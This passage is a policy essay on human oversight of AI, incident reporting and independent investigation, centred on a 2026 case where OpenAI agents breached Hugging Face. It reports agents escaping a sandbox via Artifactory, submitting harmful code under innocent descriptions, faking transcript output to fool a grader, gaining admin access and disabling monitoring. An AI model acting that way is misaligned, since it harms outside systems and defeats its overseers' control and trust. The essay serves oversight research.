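A person and a machine together can also do better than the person alone. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 39.5 per cent of examinations while they used AI, up from 31.9 per cent. The AI marked suspicious spots, but the doctor still had to look at the bowel and decide, which is a much more active job than approving a finished result.

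Feedback seems especially important. Together, a bonus and immediate feedback doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice, but the experiment did not test them separately, so we cannot tell which helped more. In ordinary work, reviewers rarely discover what they have missed. An employer can change that by planting known errors among the real work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

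Planted errors also let the employer measure how well the safeguard works. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, the employer has some evidence that the check works on errors of that kind. Reviewers who know about the practice may become more alert than usual, but this matters less than it does with AI models that recognise tests, because reviewers have to be alert all the time as long as they can't tell which errors are planted.

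### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. Most companies' coding agents would fall outside this category.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

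- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

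These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates with an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

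The list covers all three ways oversight might fail, and it rightly starts with the system's design. It is weakest on automation bias. Being aware of a bias does not remove it, and even the participants who had a bonus and immediate feedback accepted most of the wrong answers. Article 14 also does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee or set a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. A company could give a well-trained employee a stop button and 2,000 decisions a day, then argue that it had complied. Regulators could reject that argument because the Act requires effective oversight, but they would need a way to measure effectiveness.

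### Control or liability

Critics of the "human in the loop" think the person often adds no control and is mainly there to take the blame, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Kroll and colleagues include monitoring after release among the methods that shift the job of noticing and controlling risks to operators and users. They would rather put controls where they are most effective or, better still, design the hazard out of the system. Their concern applies, for example, to a reviewer whose workload has doubled and who can't see how the machine reached its answer.

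Defenders of human oversight can reply that removing the person would remove the only part of the system able to object for a reason nobody programmed. Making somebody responsible may also improve the checking, since people in the experiments rejected more bad advice when they had something to gain from being right. Having a human operator does not always protect the manufacturer from legal responsibility either. The Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France although it did not rule out crew errors, and Article 14 makes the system's provider, rather than the person overseeing it, responsible for making oversight possible.

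The critics are right about many existing arrangements, but their objection is strongest where reviewers cannot realistically refuse. An organisation can check whether its reviewers can refuse by asking how long they have for each decision, how often they say no, what happens to those who delay a release, and what share of planted errors they catch. If it cannot answer these questions, it has no evidence for counting the reviewers as a safeguard in its safety case, and no good reason to blame them when an error gets through.

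## Reporting, investigating and documenting AI incidents

Real failures can teach more than errors planted to test a safeguard in a drill, but only if somebody reports and examines them. The hospitals that used the Therac-25 did not know of each other's accidents, and for months the only people looking for a cause worked for the manufacturer. After Ariane 5 and Air France 447, independent inquiries examined the recovered equipment and recordings.

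The investigation of AI incidents falls somewhere in between. Outside researchers examined the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 within weeks. But OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, invited the researchers, agreed on the questions with them and could remove confidential material from their report.

### Who knew what, and when

For several days in July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It also went to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had the agents' logs but, according to its technical report, did not connect them to the intrusion until 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

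OpenAI had been just as quick two weeks earlier. On 5 July it discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, the internal store from which they fetched software packages, and on 6 July it reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog. Software companies have reported flaws to each other in this way for decades, but they have no comparable routine for reporting agents that misbehave.

OpenAI was slower in another case. It learned in August 2026 that its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Until then, the Australians had no reason to check their records or change their passwords. A company may need time to work out what its agents did, and OpenAI was reviewing a great deal of past activity, but it could have sent a short warning first and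 an explanation later.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two reports on the Hugging Face attack appeared on 26 August, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page report by outside researchers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

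The researchers' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Almost all the evidence came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been leaving each other messages since May and broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The researchers also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

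The data Wijk and colleagues received on their first two visits was far from complete. They took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to match each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to the roughly 285 transcripts they had. That is 20 per cent, but with so few messages the true share could have been from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30 per cent. It then invited the researchers back and gave them a much larger set, which they estimate contained a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

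This is good investigative practice, and OpenAI deserves credit for responding to it. But the researchers had asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI initially preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take longer. If OpenAI had not changed its mind, the outside report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

The final set had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need

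1,300 × 750,000 / 250 ≈ 3.9 million minutes

which is more than 30 years of full-time work. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The AI agents made mistakes, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed.

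The records were also less trustworthy than a flight recorder's, because these agents worked hard to falsify their transcripts. They believed that a scoring program would read the transcripts and fail the agents for cheating. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked output, all of it in small and obvious tests. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

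### What an air accident investigator could have demanded

An EU regulation of 2010 gives air accident investigators powers that Wijk and colleagues did not have.

| | Hugging Face inquiry | Air accident inquiry in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it happens | The company | The law, for accidents and serious incidents |
| Who sets its scope | The company and the researchers, by agreement | The investigating authority |
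| Access to evidence | What the company provides | Immediate access to the wreckage, control of the flight recorders, and a right to question witnesses and see the manufacturer's records |
| Who controls the published text | The company could remove non-public information | The authority, after the companies have commented on a draft |

OpenAI used its right to make redactions. For example, it limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report had more than 100. The researchers could describe the general terms of the arrangement, and they said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

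The researchers also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing. They stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of access would not face this pressure, because their access would not depend on an invitation.

The report by Wijk and colleagues was independent in some respects. The researchers chose their own methods within the agreed scope, challenged the completeness of OpenAI's data and published the limits of their work. One critic therefore went too far in arguing, in the readers' comments, that the report could not be called independent "in any sense".

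The Ariane 5 inquiry is perhaps a closer comparison to the Hugging Face case than Air France 447 is, since agencies with a stake in the rocket appointed the inquiry board. But the board could ask why the tests and reviews had missed the fault, and many of its most useful recommendations came from that question. In the Hugging Face case, that question was outside the researchers' scope, so the public has only OpenAI's answer to it.

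### Which incidents companies must report

Three sets of rules cover incidents that involve the most advanced AI models.

| Law | In force from | Main threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
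| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Models presumed to pose a "systemic risk", generally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations | "Without undue delay" |

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* is the source for the California threshold, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* is the source for the deadlines. According to the law firm ZwillGen, all developers of frontier models must report incidents. O'Melveny describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but these apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice adds firm deadlines to Article 55. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other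 serious harm. Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk systems.

California's deadlines matter less than its definition of an incident. SB 53 requires a report in four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.
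- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and no published estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if it fell into the fourth category. Whether it did is debatable. The agents tried to fool a scoring program, but Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The Medicare case raises the same doubt. Even when SB 53 applies, the report goes to a Californian state office, not to the organisation whose systems the agents entered.

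At the time of the Therac-25, American rules required medical device manufacturers to report dangerous malfunctions even if they hurt nobody. A similar rule for AI would cover an agent that breaks out of a test environment and does little damage. It would also produce many more reports, so regulators would need enough staff to read them.

The public can't find out from the state whether OpenAI reported the attack, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Lawmakers and the governor may see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, and starting in 2027 the state will publish a report about the incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker, but other developers need to learn what went wrong. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's public statement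 prompted it to look.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Regular audits would give officials another source of information. Illinois' SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), and its audits begin in 2028.

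Many of the other commitments are voluntary, including the accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, in which they promised "robust internal controls". The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws have also asked the companies to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of development, with outside bodies to verify it. The lawmakers do not see the pact as a substitute for legislation.

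### The case for a standing investigator

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is now looking at the Hugging Face attack. His office has the power to demand evidence, but its purpose is to enforce the law. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported, and sued the company on 16 November.

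California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

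California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why aviation separates safety inquiries from blame. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta bases his case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, such as its discovery that agents inside the company could switch off monitoring. He is entitled to use them, and he also accuses the company of a lack of transparency. But other companies may decide it is safer to publish less. They would have less reason to withhold information if a separate body investigated incidents and courts could make only limited use of its findings.

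METR has proposed part of such a system. It wants companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The critic who denied that the Hugging Face report was independent went further, calling for the kind of access that America's air accident investigators have, and for a law to require it if companies did not agree.

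*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of whole companies, with extra reviews after serious incidents. It describes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The paper also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that already exists for auditors of company accounts in the United States. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they may benefit from the demand for audits.

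A standing investigator would face several practical difficulties:

- It would need expensive computing power. OpenAI raised its limit on how fast Wijk and colleagues could use its models tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.
- It would see trade secrets. Air accident investigators do too, and the law restricts what they may disclose.
- It would have to choose its cases. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies, and no investigator could spend three years on each, as the BEA did on Air France 447.
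- Companies might keep fewer records if an investigator could seize them. The law would therefore also have to specify which records they must keep, as aviation rules do for flight recorders.

The last difficulty is the most serious, because an investigator can do little without logs. But none of these difficulties justifies letting a company decide whether anyone investigates it. A small body could start with the worst cases and hire outside experts. It would also need its own analysis tools, so that it did not have to rely on a model involved in the incident.

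### System cards

AI companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing the model's intended uses, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. SB 53 makes some of this compulsory. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third parties were involved, and they may include the summary in a system card (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

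But the duty to publish applies only when a developer makes a model available to others. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have needed a system card. For models used only inside a company, large developers must send summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments to the state, and these summaries are confidential too.

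A system card is also not an argument that a model is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work to make AI more reliable, but they do not count it as assurance unless it justifies a limit on how often the system will fail. A card may show that a new model refuses more harmful requests than the previous one without establishing any such limit.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run may continue. This makes sense because the first warning signs of the Hugging Face attack appeared during training. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open the files its task required, so it tried to break through Artifactory to reach the internet. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded.

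If OpenAI had written a safety case for those runs, one claim would have been that agents without permission could not reach the internet. The evidence would have included the network's design and the results of attempts to break out. The claim would also have depended on the assumption that the agents could use Artifactory, which they all shared, only to fetch software. The events of May would have disproved both the claim and the assumption, six weeks before the attack.

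That would have helped only if the people who noticed the forbidden internet access had known that the safety case assumed there was none, and had been authorized to stop the run. A safety case should therefore list the observations that would prove it wrong and name the person who must act on them. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

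Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become a ritual. They object that companies audit and document their models without showing how this leads to safer outcomes. They put more trust in senior safety staff, honest self-criticism after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who persistently look for problems.

AECL's fault tree supports their warning, since it gave precise probabilities but left out programming errors. But curmudgeons need something specific to criticise, and a written claim is easier to attack than a general feeling that the system is safe. Companies could test whether their safety cases are more than a ritual by inserting a false claim into a draft, such as a network test that never took place, and seeing whether any of the people who approve it refuse to sign.
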